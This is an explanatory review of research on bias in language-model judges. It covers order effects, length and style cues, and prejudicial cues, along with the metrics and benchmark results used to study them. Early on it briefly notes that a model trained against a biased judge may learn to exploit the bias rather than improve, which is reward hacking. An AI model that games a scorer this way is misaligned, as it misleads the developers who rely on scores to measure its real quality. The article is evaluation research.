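# Do language models judge more fairly as they get larger, read longer contexts and run faster? The evidence on bias

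## What bias in a model's judgement is, and how it is measured

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network that has learned from a great deal of text to continue whatever text it receives, so it can respond to written requests, or prompts. An LLM judge is an LLM that someone uses to evaluate something, for example to score an essay, compare two answers or decide on a job application. Its judgement is biased when the verdict depends systematically on a feature that ought not to matter, such as which answer came first in the prompt or whether the applicant is a woman. Researchers measure bias by changing only that feature and counting how often the verdict changes.

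LLM judges spread because human assessors are slow and expensive. Yagubyan (2026), in *The Coin Flip Judge?*, lists their main uses in AI development as ranking competing models' outputs, filling public leaderboards, and training reward models, which score a model's answers during its training so that it learns to produce more of what scores well. A model trained against a biased judge may therefore learn to exploit the bias instead of improving (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *Toward robust LLM-based judges*). Companies also use language models to moderate posts and screen job applicants. Claims Journal (2026), in *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools*, reported that the software company Workday must face claims in court over how its AI tools, which may or may not use language models, screened out applicants at other firms.

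### The forms a verdict takes

When a judge scores a single response, it receives an instruction I, a question Q and the response R, and returns a number. Ye, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Justice or Prejudice?*, write this as y = LLM(I, Q, R). When it compares two responses, the prompt contains both and the output names the better one, y = LLM(I, Q, R₁, R₂). Ye and colleagues mostly use comparisons, because context easily sways scores when the judge has no reference answer. But in a comparison one answer has to come first, and the order can affect the verdict. Comparison can also produce a winner when the answers are nearly equal. Yagubyan's judges regularly picked one of two answers even though the scores they gave them separately differed, on average, by less than half a point out of ten.

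Other judges answer only yes or no. In *Does Thinking Help Fairness?*, Pan, Daly and colleagues (2026) turned records of real people into short written profiles and asked models whether the person earned more than $50,000, would reoffend within two years, or would default on a credit card the next month.

Most LLM judges write their verdict as text. Discriminative reward models, as Zhou and colleagues call them, instead map each response directly to a number. Because these models score one response at a time, answer order cannot affect the score, but length, tone and signs of social group still can.

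### Bias, error and noise

Zhou and colleagues say a verdict should ideally depend only on how well each response does the task. In practice it also depends on irrelevant cues, which are features of the response or the surrounding prompt that should not affect the verdict. Their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers twelve: length, citations, attractive formatting, a confident tone, agreement with the user, emotional tone, specific-looking detail, a claim that most people favour one answer, a phrase that makes the later answer look like a second thought, position in the prompt, and statements of the writer's gender or race. Whether a cue is irrelevant depends on the task; length, for example, matters if the instruction asked for fifty words.

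A prejudicial cue is an irrelevant cue that signals a person's social group, such as race, sex or dialect. One of the benchmark's examples puts "I am a woman" in front of a correct answer about which of two decimals is larger. It makes sense to separate these cues from other irrelevant cues. A model that favours long answers distorts a ranking, but one that marks down black applicants treats particular people unfairly and may break the law. A change to the model that fixes one of these faults may also not fix the other.

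Bias is different from plain error. If a judge prefers the answer that the square root of 36 is 7 "because" 7 times 7 is 36, it has failed at arithmetic, but no irrelevant cue drew it to the wrong answer. Zhou and colleagues criticise earlier benchmarks, including one by Ye and colleagues, for counting such errors as bias. The twelve biases in Ye and colleagues' benchmark include overlooking a fallacy. If arithmetic errors count as bias, a model that gets better at arithmetic will look fairer even if its response to irrelevant cues has not changed.

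Accuracy itself needs some care. A judge that guesses between two equally common labels agrees with human assessors half the time, so Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, recommend a measure that corrects for chance, Cohen's kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

With 80% observed agreement and 50% expected by chance, kappa is 0.6.

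A model's verdicts can also be noisy, meaning that the same prompt can produce different verdicts on different runs. A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and the software usually picks a word at random according to those probabilities. A setting called temperature controls the randomness. At zero, the software picks the most likely word each time, which removes most of the variation but not always all. Yagubyan ran each comparison 50 times and computed the share of runs that did not give the most common verdict. Yagubyan calls this share the "flip rate", but Norman and colleagues use that name for changes in verdict after the answers swap order, so "repeat instability" would be clearer. Yagubyan also shuffled the order of the two answers between runs, so the share may reflect order effects as well as noise.

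A judge can be consistent and still be biased. Norman and colleagues give the extreme example of a judge that always picks the first answer, which is perfectly consistent but as biased as a judge can be. Ye and colleagues therefore rerun each comparison twice, once unchanged and once with the cue added. Their consistency rate is the share of verdicts that stay the same in the unchanged rerun, and their robustness rate is the share that stay the same when the cue is added. If the consistency rate is 95% and the robustness rate is 80%, the cue accounts for roughly 15 percentage points of the changed verdicts, and the other 5 would have occurred without it.

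### Measuring the effect of order and other cues

Position bias is a tendency to favour an option because of where it appears in the prompt. The usual test shows the judge each pair twice, with the order reversed the second time. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, an influential early study of LLM judges, reported in 2023 how often a verdict survived the swap, along with the shares of cases biased toward the first and toward the second answer. Norman and colleagues summarise the lean of a judge over all its verdicts as

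aggregate position bias = |P(first wins) − 0.5|

where P(first wins) is the share of verdicts that go to whichever answer came first. The value runs from 0 to 0.5. The flip rate instead looks at pairs one by one:

flip rate = pairs whose verdict changes when the order changes / all pairs

Aggregate position bias can be zero even when the flip rate is high. Suppose a judge sees 100 pairs of answers, each in both orders, and gives 200 verdicts. It picks the same answer both times on 60 pairs, the first slot both times on 20, and the second slot both times on the other 20. The first slot gets 60 wins from the first group, 40 from the second and none from the third. That is 100 wins out of 200, so P(first wins) is 0.5 and the aggregate position bias is zero. The flip rate is 40%, because the judge changed its answer when the order changed on 40 of the 100 pairs.

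In general, if f₁ is the share of pairs on which the first slot wins twice and f₂ the share on which the second slot wins twice, the flip rate is f₁ + f₂ and the aggregate bias is |f₁ − f₂| / 2. Opposite leanings therefore add to the flip rate but cancel out in the aggregate bias. *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries* (Zarei, Chang and colleagues, 2026) reports a real result close to the invented case. In one prompt layout, the model GPT-OSS-120b followed the first slot on 11.3% of pairs and the second on 12.3%. Its flip rate would be nearly 24%, but its aggregate bias would be a negligible 0.005.

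The flip rate is also an imperfect measure, because it counts noise as well as bias. A judge that tossed a fair coin for every verdict would pick the same slot twice for half of all pairs, so it would have a flip rate of 50% without any bias. Some of GPT-OSS-120b's flips are probably noise, since about 15% of its verdicts changed between identical calls. Only repeating the same prompt can show how much of a flip rate is bias.

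Ties also complicate the count, because a judge that may answer "equal" can prefer one summary in one order and call a tie in the other. Zarei and colleagues count such a pair as a disagreement but not as a reversal. A study that reports only reversals leaves these pairs out, which makes the judge look more consistent.

For cues other than order, Zhou and colleagues use the bias sensitivity rate:

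bias sensitivity rate = verdicts that were correct and become wrong once the cue is added / verdicts that were correct

A judge that gets 80 of 100 comparisons right, then gets 12 of those 80 wrong when a fake citation is added to the worse answer, has a rate of 15%. Zhou and colleagues built such cases from pairs of answers with a known human preference. They had a model rewrite each pair so that the worse answer gained the feature being tested and the better one lost it. A second model then removed pairs in which the rewriting seemed to have changed which answer was better. Counting only comparisons the judge first got right excludes most errors caused by lack of knowledge rather than bias.

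This measure includes some noise, because some correct verdicts would turn wrong on a rerun anyway. Zhou and colleagues check for this by counting changes in both directions. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 384 verdicts went from right to wrong and 291 from wrong to right. Their position test only moves the better answer from first to second, so a judge that favours the second answer will score well on it. The flip rate is therefore a safer measure of bias from answer order.

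### Measuring decisions about people

Where the cue is prejudicial, the natural experiment is to change the person's protected attribute (sex or race, say) and nothing else. Pan and colleagues define

counterfactual flip rate = pairs of profiles that receive different decisions / all pairs

where the two profiles in a pair differ only in that attribute. Alongside it they report

group disparity = |P(yes, given group A) − P(yes, given group B)|

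which compares the rates of favourable decisions in two populations. Again the two can conflict. If changing the applicant's sex alters 20 decisions in 100, ten in favour of women and ten in favour of men, the approval rates stay equal while a fifth of the decisions turn on sex. Conversely, a judge that pays no attention to sex and a great deal to income will never flip, and will still approve men more often wherever men earn more. Whether that second result is unfair is a moral and legal question that no formula settles. For the narrower question of whether the model itself reacts to a cue, the counterfactual flip rate is the more direct evidence. It has its own limit, because a profile can carry indirect signs of sex or race that a change of one word leaves in place.

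Much of the research on stereotypes uses a question set called the Bias Benchmark for Question Answering, or BBQ. *BBQ* (Parrish, Chen and colleagues, 2021) expands 325 handwritten templates, each based on a documented stereotype, into 58,492 multiple-choice questions. They cover nine characteristics, such as age, religion and disability, and two combinations of them. In one template, a girl and a boy stay behind after a maths class to talk to the teacher. The model is asked who is bad at maths and can choose the girl, the boy or a phrase meaning "unknown". This ambiguous context doesn't support either child as the answer, so "unknown" is correct. The clear, or "disambiguated", version adds that one child found the class too easy and the other was afraid of failing, so the context now contains the answer and "unknown" is wrong.

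Each context also comes with the opposite question, who is good at maths, to detect models that name the girl whatever the question. The two people swap roles, so the evidence in the clear version contradicts the stereotype as often as it supports it. The order in which the text mentions them also varies, as a further control.

The bias score in the clear contexts is

s = 2 × (answers that fit the stereotype / answers other than "unknown") − 1

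which runs from −1, where every such answer goes against the stereotype, to +1, where every one fits it. In ambiguous contexts Parrish and colleagues compute the same quantity and multiply it by (1 − accuracy), since a biased answer does more harm the more often it occurs. Say a model answers 100 ambiguous questions with 80 "unknowns", 15 stereotyped answers and 5 that go the other way. The fraction is 15/20, so s is 0.5, and multiplying by the error rate of 0.2 gives 0.1.

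Answering "unknown" or declining to choose is called abstention. BBQ needs both halves because a model that always abstains gets a perfect result on the ambiguous half but fails every question on the clear half. Parrish and colleagues warn against reading a bias score near zero as proof of fairness, because most characteristics have only about 25 templates and these reflect stereotypes current in the United States. The questions have been public since 2021, so a recent model may have been trained on them.

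### Three expectations about progress

Some people expect technical progress to make models fairer judges, and each of their reasons leads to a prediction that these measures can test.

A model's size, or scale, is the number of its parameters, the values that training adjusts. Larger models should understand the task better. Zarei and colleagues suggest that a judge falls back on position when it cannot tell which of two summaries is better. If so, a judge that can tell more often should rely on position less. Zhou and colleagues think that greater capacity and wider knowledge probably explain why general-purpose models resisted misleading cues better than models specially trained to judge. If these explanations are right, flip rates and bias sensitivity rates should fall as models get larger.

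Context length is the amount of text a model receives in one request, and the context window is the most it can accept. Longer contexts should hold more relevant evidence, and a judge that can read the whole personnel file has less need to guess from a name. BBQ gives some early support for this, since the models of 2021 showed much weaker bias when the context contained the answer. But the extra evidence in BBQ was only a sentence or two, all of it relevant, so the result may not hold for a file of several hundred pages.

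Faster and cheaper inference, the running of a trained model, should allow more checking, because a user can ask the same question many times, reverse the order of the options, or consult several models. Yagubyan calculated that a majority vote needed 11 runs, on average, to match the verdict of 50 runs with 95% probability. Voting reduces noise, but its effect on bias depends on what varies between the runs. If the order stays the same, a judge that always favours the first option will favour it in every run.

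### Why size is hard to isolate

The expectation about larger models is the hardest of these to test, because size seldom changes alone. A newer generation of a model usually differs from its predecessor in training data and training methods as well as in size. Developers of commercial models rarely publish parameter counts. Norman and colleagues, who compared 21 judges from nine providers, list a release date and a price for each judge but not its size. Price is a poor substitute for size. They list both GPT-4o, from May 2024, and GPT-5.4, from March 2026, at $2.50 per million input tokens (word fragments), but the matching price doesn't mean the two models are the same size.

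Models also differ in whether they can write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer, as many recent ones can. Norman and colleagues suppressed this reasoning in seven of their judges to keep the comparison even. That was sensible, but their results for those seven describe a setting many users would not choose. Even a published parameter count can be ambiguous. Qwen3-235B, one of the models whose summaries Zarei and colleagues used, has 235 billion parameters, but only 22 billion are active at a time.

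Training alone can greatly change how biased a model is. Zhou and colleagues tested five reward models built on the same base, Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, and their overall bias sensitivity rates ranged from 11.4% to 26.6%. Because rates can vary this much at a fixed size, a gap between a small old model and a large new one is weak evidence about the effect of size. A better comparison gives the same prompts to models from one family, released together in several sizes with similar training. Parrish and colleagues made an early, limited comparison of this kind in 2021, when they ran BBQ on the Base and Large versions of two models, RoBERTa and DeBERTaV3.

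## Answer order: do larger and newer models depend on it less?

Multiple-choice exams are the simplest place to look for an effect of order, because one option is right and the others are wrong. Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, used MMLU, a set of about 14,000 exam questions in 57 subjects, each with four options labelled A to D. They ran the whole set four times, with the correct answer always at A in the first run, always at B in the second, and so on. A model that ignored order would score the same in every run, so they measured

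gap = accuracy at the best position − accuracy at the worst position

Five of the eight models belong to one family, Alibaba's Qwen3, so this is close to a within-family comparison, which best isolates the effect of size. The models ran at temperature zero with reasoning mode off. Each answered under four prompts: the bare question, the question after five solved examples, and each of these with a request to think step by step. The table gives the gaps in percentage points. The last column averages Chinese, Arabic, Japanese and Spanish, and is best compared with the English step-by-step column, which uses the same prompt.

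| Model | Parameters | English, bare question | English, step by step | English, all four prompts | Other languages, step by step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.7 billion | 15.3 | 5.1 | 20.7 | 18.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 6.6 | 5.0 | 5.4 | 9.2 |
| Qwen3-30B | 30 billion | 8.6 | 3.4 | 8.2 | 16.1 |
| Qwen3-32B | 32 billion | 7.8 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 9.8 |
| Qwen3-235B | 235 billion | 12.1 | 2.7 | 6.6 | 4.6 |
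| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 685 billion | 1.6 | 3.4 | 4.0 | 8.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4 | 1.6 trillion | 8.1 | 1.5 | 4.6 | 2.6 |
| GPT-5.2 | undisclosed | 3.6 | 3.6 | 4.4 | 9.2 |

Li and colleagues conclude that scaling up a model significantly reduces position bias. Their English averages support this from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, where the gap falls from 20.7 points to 5.4. In larger models, the gap varies between about 4 and 8 points without declining steadily. DeepSeek-V4 has a slightly larger average gap than Qwen3-32B, and on the bare question Qwen3-235B has nearly twice the gap of Qwen3-8B.

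Even the improvement at the first step depends heavily on a single result. With the five solved examples in the prompt, Qwen3-1.7B lost 56.9 points when the correct answer moved from A to B. Excluding that prompt, the average is 8.6 points for the 1.7-billion model and 5.1 for the 8-billion one, a much smaller improvement. Li and colleagues suspect that the examples caused the drop, because their correct answers may not be evenly spread over the four letters. DeepSeek-V3.2's gap also grew, from 1.6 points on the bare question to 10.1 with the examples.

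Total parameter count may also be the wrong measure of size, because Qwen3-235B and Qwen3-30B use only a fraction of their parameters at a time. Qwen3-235B uses 22 billion, and *Tampered ML* (Ebadian, Alamdari and colleagues, 2026) gives 3.3 billion for Qwen3-30B. Sorted by active parameters, the Qwen averages are 20.7, 8.2, 5.4, 6.6 and 3.8. This decline is smoother than the one by total parameters, but it still flattens. Five models are too few to settle which count matters.

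The results in other languages are more uneven. GPT-5.2 had a gap of 20.8 points in Chinese but no more than 6.0 in Arabic, Japanese or Spanish. Qwen3-32B had a gap of 2.6 points in Chinese and 29.5 in Arabic. These runs used 1,425 questions per position, so chance alone could produce a gap of perhaps two points, but not twenty. Size does seem to help, since Qwen3-235B and DeepSeek-V4 have the two smallest average gaps. Still, GPT-5.2's average is the same as Qwen3-8B's, and testing it only in English would not have revealed its large gap in Chinese.

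### Easy questions hide the effect

A small gap on MMLU may only mean that the questions are easy, since changing the order of the options can have little effect when a model knows nearly every answer. Tamba (2026), in *Position Bias is Hidden Behind Ceiling Effects*, tested GPT-4o-mini, Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 3 on five MMLU subjects, using all 24 possible orders of the options for each question. Statistical tests could detect position bias only where the model's accuracy was between roughly 60% and 95%. Models above that range made too few errors to show a pattern, and below it the general difficulty of the questions obscured the effect of order. Tamba places every frontier model above the range on standard MMLU, and concludes that a missing signal there means "not measurable, not unbiased".

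The exact limits depend on how many questions a study uses. Tamba made 24,000 calls across four models, while Li and colleagues asked each model more than 56,000 questions per prompt and could detect differences of a point or two. But the warning applies to any benchmark on which models score almost perfectly. It may also explain why the gaps are larger outside English, where the same models may be less confident in their answers.

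These exams also can't distinguish a preference for the first position from a preference for the letter A, because the labels stay in alphabetical order when the correct answer moves. Exam questions also have one right answer, while most LLM judges choose between two answers that both have merits.

### Comparing two answers

The largest study of such choices is the audit by Norman and colleagues, who ran 21 judges in March and April 2026. The judges compared 2,391 pairs of answers to open-ended questions from MT-Bench, for which experts had already stated a preference. They also compared 350 harder pairs from JudgeBench, in mathematics, coding and other fields, where one answer is objectively correct. Each judge saw the pairs in both orders at temperature zero, and the audit repeated each comparison three to five times for 17 of the judges.

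Before testing the newest models, Norman and colleagues predicted that three models built for reasoning would all have an aggregate position bias below 0.05 on MT-Bench. Only Gemini 3.1 Pro did, at 0.038. GPT-5.4 scored 0.083 and DeepSeek V3.2 scored 0.094. This hardly tested the effect of reasoning, though, because the audit had suppressed it in all three models.

Price and presumed size did not predict the aggregate scores well either. Gemini 2.5 Pro had the lowest bias, 0.002, while the cheaper Gemini 2.5 Flash had 0.125. The order was reversed for OpenAI's models, with GPT-5.4-mini at 0.013 and the full GPT-5.4 at 0.083. The smallest judge in the audit, Qwen 3 8B, did have the highest score, 0.192.

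These aggregate scores may count ties as bias, however. If a judge must always pick one answer, its flip rate has to be at least twice its aggregate bias, because f₁ + f₂ cannot be smaller than |f₁ − f₂|. Nine of the 17 judges with both figures have flip rates below that minimum. Qwen 3 8B, for instance, has a flip rate of 19%, when the minimum would be 38%. Ties may explain this, because MT-Bench allows them and each one lowers the first answer's share of wins. A judge that called a fifth of all comparisons ties and split the rest evenly would have an aggregate bias of 0.1 even if order had no effect on its choices.

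The flip rates seem to follow model size and generation more consistently. GPT-5.4-mini flipped on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs and GPT-5.4 on 11.4%, so the smaller model's low aggregate score came from leanings that cancelled out, or from ties. The difference was wider on JudgeBench, at 19.6% against 10.5%. Claude Opus 4.6 flipped less often than the lower-priced Claude Sonnet 4.6 on both benchmarks. Newer generations also mostly flipped less often. Claude Sonnet 4, from May 2025, flipped on 14.6% of JudgeBench pairs and its successor Sonnet 4.6 on 8.5%. From GPT-4.1 to GPT-5.4, the rate fell from 18.1% to 10.5% on JudgeBench but rose from 7.8% to 11.4% on MT-Bench.

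The most accurate judges on JudgeBench, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, changed their verdict on only about 2% of its pairs when the answers swapped places. GPT-4o-mini and Qwen 3 8B did so on 38% and 37%. Part of the link between accuracy and consistency is automatic, since a judge that changes its verdict must be wrong in one of the two orders. Still, on this evidence, the best models of early 2026 had nearly stopped depending on answer order.

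### Pairs that are nearly equal

Other tests of the same models had very different results. In April 2026, Lech Mazur (@LechMazur) published a benchmark that shows a judge model two lightly edited versions of the same story, then shows them again in the opposite order. At launch, the median model switched its preferred version in 45% of the cases where it made a clear choice both times. GPT-5.4, with its reasoning effort set to high, was the worst at 66%. For a story about a midnight bakery, it answered "1" to both prompts and so picked a different version each time.

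The models chose the first story in 63% of cases on average, compared with the 50% expected from random choice. They also rated a story 0.26 points higher, on a scale of 1 to 7, when it came first. The median flip rate of 45% could in principle be mostly noise, since random choice alone gives 50%, but a flip rate of 66% is more than random choice would normally produce and requires a real lean toward one position.

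A model's ranking depends partly on how often it makes a clear choice. Xiaomi's MiMo V2 Pro had the lowest flip rate, 20%, but made a clear choice in only 55% of cases. Mazur considered ByteDance's Seed2.0 Pro and DeepSeek V3.2 the best of the models that usually did choose, although DeepSeek V3.2 had one of the higher aggregate scores in the 21-judge audit. He wrote that he built the benchmark because GPT-5.4 kept flipping in his own everyday comparisons, so it is not surprising that the test exposes this weakness in GPT-5.4.

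Judges flip at similar rates when they compare summaries of the same text. Zarei and colleagues had four judges choose between summaries without allowing ties. GPT-OSS-120b had the lowest flip rate, at 24%, and DeepSeek-V3.1, which is more than five times as large, had the highest, at 53%. In the audit, GPT-OSS-120b had flipped on only 5% of MT-Bench pairs.

With stories and summaries, neither answer may be better in many cases. Ebadian and colleagues avoided this problem by using pairs that are almost identical but have a known winner. They took experiment plans from published machine-learning papers and had a model plant one methodological flaw in a copy of each. The typical plan was about 1,050 words long, and the typical edit changed 2% of it. Judges saw each of the 1,858 pairs in both orders and had to name the sounder plan. People with graduate training in the field checked a sample,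 from which the researchers estimate that 86% of the pairs contain a real and consequential flaw.

A judge that is right in one order and wrong in the other has flipped, so the study's count of such cases gives a flip rate. Five of the judges also appear in the audit:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | Tampered ML |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 3.8% | 2.2% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 4.1% | 8.5% | 30% |
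| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 12.3% | 16.4% | 30% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 3.5% | 2.0% | 14% |
| GPT-5.4 | 11.4% | 10.5% | 16% |

Claude Opus 4.6 was one of the steadiest judges in the audit, but on Tampered ML it was the least steady of those with a published count. The models could reason for longer on Tampered ML, where reasoning was on, than in the audit, so a lack of reasoning doesn't explain the higher rates. Some of the rise comes from the selection of pairs, because Ebadian and colleagues removed pairs that several models had already solved in both orders, which left a harder set. Some also comes from noise, since each model judged each order only once, but noise can't explain why models that were right in only one order were usually right when the sound plan came first.

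Tampered ML also allows a fairly clean comparison of model sizes. The reasoning versions of Qwen3-30B and Qwen3-235B flipped on 28.1% and 28.5% of pairs, so having nearly eight times as many parameters made almost no difference. Flip rates generally fell across generations, but not at every step. OpenAI's models went from 21% (GPT-5.2) to 16% (GPT-5.4) and 14% (GPT-5.5). Anthropic's Opus models went from 33% (Opus 4.5) to 47% (Opus 4.6) and then 23% (Opus 4.7), and the published accuracies of Opus 5 imply a rate between 16% and 20%. Sonnet's rate rose from 24% in version 4.5 to 30% in version 4.6.

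### A model that may reconcile these results

How can GPT-5.4 flip on 11% of pairs in one test and 66% in another? A simple equation offers a possible answer. It is an illustration and not an established law:

P(choose first) = σ(kΔ + b)

Here Δ is how much better the first answer is than the second (negative if it is worse). The judge's discernment, k, is how strongly it responds to a real difference in quality. The effect of answer order is b, which is positive for a judge that favors the first answer. The function σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1. If the answers are equally good and order has no effect, the result is σ(0), or 50%.

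Suppose the better of two answers leads by Δ. The judge picks it with probability σ(kΔ + b) when it comes first and σ(kΔ − b) when it comes second. The difference between the two is the gap that order creates. With b fixed at 0.8, and each verdict treated as a separate draw, the equation gives:

| kΔ | Picks the better answer when it is first | Picks it when it is second | Gap | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
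| 0 (a tie) | 69.0% | 31.0% | 38.0 points | 57% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 90.0% | 7.8 points | 12% |
| 6 | 99.9% | 99.5% | 0.4 points | 0.7% |

The pull of order is the same in every row, but it decides many verdicts when the answers are equal and almost none when one is clearly better. If a new model has twice the discernment of an old one, a pair in the second row moves to the third, and the gap nearly disappears even though the pull has not changed. When two answers are equal in quality, more discernment doesn't help, and the gap stays at 38 points.

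GPT-5.4's two results fit this pattern. A pull of b = 1.28 gives a flip rate of 66% at a tie and 11% at kΔ = 3.4. Those values would make sense if the story edits hardly matter and the MT-Bench answers usually differ in quality. But anyone can fit two results with two free numbers, and the tests used different reasoning settings. The match therefore shows only that the results need not contradict each other.

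In this model, the judge favors whichever option comes first when the difference in quality is smaller than b/k. Doubling k halves that range, so better judges should flip less often on an ordinary mix of pairs, as the audit found. In practice, however, the pairs may get closer in quality as judges improve. Developers compare two strong models whose answers are both good, and employers ask for help with shortlists that already exclude the weak candidates.

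### Studies that vary the quality gap

The equation predicts that order effects shrink as the difference between the options becomes clearer. Shi, Ma and colleagues, in *Judging the Judges*, found this in more than 150,000 judgements by 15 LLM judges on 22 tasks. Position bias depended strongly on the quality gap between the two answers and little on prompt length.

Labruna, Gallo and Da San Martino ran a more controlled test in *Positional Bias in Binary Question Answering*. They gave five models 7,609 questions in Italian, each with a right answer and a plausible wrong one. When the models also got a passage containing the answer, four of them (Gemma 3 12B, Gemini 1.5, Gemini 2 and Phi-4 14B) had gaps of about two points or less between the two answer orders, while Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of nine. Without the passage, the gaps on the same questions and options rose to 3 points for Gemma,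 7 for Gemini 2, 12 for Phi-4, 15 for Gemini 1.5 and 37 for Llama. Some of Llama's gap comes from unusable replies, which were much more common in one order than the other.

So the size of the effect roughly follows the equation, but its direction does not. Without the passage, Phi-4 did better when the right answer came second. When Labruna and colleagues replaced both options with absurd ones, so that neither was right, the same model strongly favoured the first. When asked which of two Reddit replies had changed someone's mind, all five models favoured the second. Gemma chose the winning reply 30% of the time when it came first and 82% when it came second. A single value of b for each model cannot produce these reversals, so the pull seems to depend on the task as well.

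The effect of answer order also varies between models, and not according to their age. *BayesJudge* (2026) tested three judges on pairs of summaries, showing each pair in both orders. Claude Haiku 4.5, from October 2025, chose whichever summary came second both times on 794 pairs, and whichever came first both times on only one. The older GPT-4o-mini also favored the second position, but less strongly, with 273 pairs against 27. DeepSeek-V4-Flash hardly favored it at all, with 68 against 38.

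Order can sway a judge even when it understands the material. Ebadian and colleagues examined the pairs that a judge got right in only one order, to see whether the correct choice had been luck. In 92% of these cases, Opus 4.6 explained its correct choice by naming the planted flaw and the right reason why it was a flaw. It could evidently find the problem, yet it chose the flawed plan when the order changed. In one example, a model called the exclusion of certain failures a red flag in one order and a good solution in the other. Order therefore affects more than the cases Labruna and colleagues describe, in which models fall back on position because the content gives them little to go on. These results are still compatible with the equation, in which the pull of position can outweigh a small but real preference.

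### Order in decisions about people

Yin, Vardi and Choudhary (2025), in *Fragile Preferences*, looked for cases where order overrules a real preference when models compare job applicants. They had GPT-4o-mini write résumés at four levels of quality for four professions, such as nurse and journalist, and selected pairs from the same level in which neither résumé consistently won. Three small models (GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Llama 3 8B) then picked the stronger candidate. All three favoured the first candidate when both were strong and the second when both were weak, although they switched at different levels of quality. The effect of order in these models therefore depends on how good the candidates are, not only on the difference between them.

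Yin and colleagues separate two explanations for such choices. In tie-breaking, the model has no preference and uses position as a default, which does little harm. In distortion, the model prefers one candidate but picks the other because of the order. At temperature zero the two look the same, because the model picks the same slot every time. In their example, option a is worth 5, option b is worth 5.1, and whichever comes first gets a bonus of 0.2. The first option always wins, so the preference for b never shows. With some randomness, b wins more often than a over many trials.

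The researchers therefore raised the temperature to 1 and repeated the comparisons. Their most extensive test used a simpler task, choosing a wall colour for a child's room. At temperature zero, each model had chosen the same slot at least 98% of the time at every quality level. At temperature 1, eight of the twelve combinations of model and quality level showed a statistically significant preference for one colour, which the effect of order had hidden at temperature zero. The results for résumés were similar, and in one case a résumé was 1.5 times as likely to win as its rival.

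The applicants' order also outweighed their sex. When GPT-4o-mini compared a man with a woman, it chose the woman 54.8% of the time and the candidate in the favoured slot 92.8% of the time. The applicants in each pair were deliberately similar, so order would matter less in a typical pool. But hiring decisions often come down to similar candidates, and for them position in a list could matter more than anything in the résumé. All three models are small and date from 2024, and a newer one may behave differently.

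Shuffling the order makes judgments fairer on average, since no candidate gets the better slot more often. Yin and colleagues point out that shuffling does not improve individual decisions, because it only randomises who benefits. Asking in both orders shows which verdicts depend on position, but averaging the two results gives both candidates the same score when the effect of position is strong.

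Scoring each option on its own removes the order of the answers but lowers accuracy. When Ebadian and colleagues had models rate each experiment plan separately from 0 to 100, every model became worse at telling the sound plan from the flawed one, by 4 to 19 percentage points. Opus 5 remained the best, at 68.8%. Opus 4.6 lost the least, as expected, since answer order had hurt it most. Order can also affect separate scores, because the instructions usually list the possible scores with a description of each. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) compared rankings made with one fixed order of that list and with a balanced set of orders. Even for GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge in the study, the top-ranked answer differed between the two in 21% to 38% of cases.

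## Length, style and authority: what size changes and what training changes

Researchers can test for position bias by swapping the order of two answers, because the answers themselves stay the same. The effects of length, formatting and tone are harder to test, because changing these features means rewriting the answer, which may also make it better or worse. Several of the disagreements below depend on how well a study separated the effects of these features from the effect of answer quality.

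### Planting a cue in the worse answer

Zhou and colleagues built JudgeBiasBench from HelpSteer3-Preference, a large collection of paired responses in which people had marked the better one. They drew 500 pairs for each of the twelve cues. For every cue except length, they kept only pairs whose worse response was at most twice as long as the better one, so that length would not interfere with the cue under study.

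Seven of the cues, such as length, formatting and confidence, are stylistic. For these, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash rewrote the answers to remove the feature from the better one and add it to the worse one. In the benchmark's running example, the worse answer is that 0.11 is greater than 0.9. The version with a citation gives volume 4 of an invented reference work as the source, and the confident version opens with "Undoubtedly".

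Two cues leave the answers unchanged. One is a claim in the prompt that most people prefer the worse answer. The other is a short phrase ("wait, wait, wait...let me think about it") placed after the better answer and before the worse one, which makes the worse answer look like a considered correction. The position test swaps the order of the answers, and the gender and race tests put a statement of identity before the better answer.

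Rewriting can accidentally improve the worse reply. In one case, a user had written "I want to argue with you", and adding attractive formatting to the worse reply turned it into a useful guide to debating. To catch such cases, the researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro judge every pair with a style or identity cue and kept a pair only if it still chose the answer that people had preferred. Of the 500 pairs for each cue, 397 survived for emotional tone but only 291 for length. Two doctoral students then examined 100 of the surviving style pairs and found that the rewriting had added the intended feature in 95 and preserved the order of quality in 97.

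The weakness of this check is that Gemini 2.5 Pro is itself an LLM judge. If a long, bad answer fools it, the benchmark discards the pair as though the rewriting had failed, and so loses the cases in which the cue works on a strong judge. The length test lost 42% of its pairs, the most of any cue, perhaps because length is hard to add without adding substance, or perhaps because it often fooled the checker. The students' review can't show which, because they saw only pairs that passed the check. They also saw just 12 to 16 pairs per cue. In 2 of the 16 formatting pairs, the rewriting had changed which answer was better, so some apparent formatting bias may be a correct preference for an answer that had improved.

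### Which cues still work

The table gives bias sensitivity rates, the percentage of correct verdicts that became wrong once the cue was present. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

| Cue | GPT-3.5-Turbo | Qwen3-8B | o4-mini | Kimi K2 | DeepSeek-R1 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 66.0 | 41.2 | 30.5 | 13.0 | 22.5 | 11.2 |
| Specific-looking detail | 45.5 | 12.5 | 5.6 | 1.4 | 10.0 | 1.7 |
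| Claim of majority support | 43.6 | 21.7 | 8.8 | 22.6 | 15.1 | 19.5 |
| Formatting | 41.1 | 22.4 | 13.7 | 12.2 | 17.6 | 22.1 |
| Agreement with the user | 39.7 | 26.9 | 14.8 | 11.9 | 9.2 | 8.1 |
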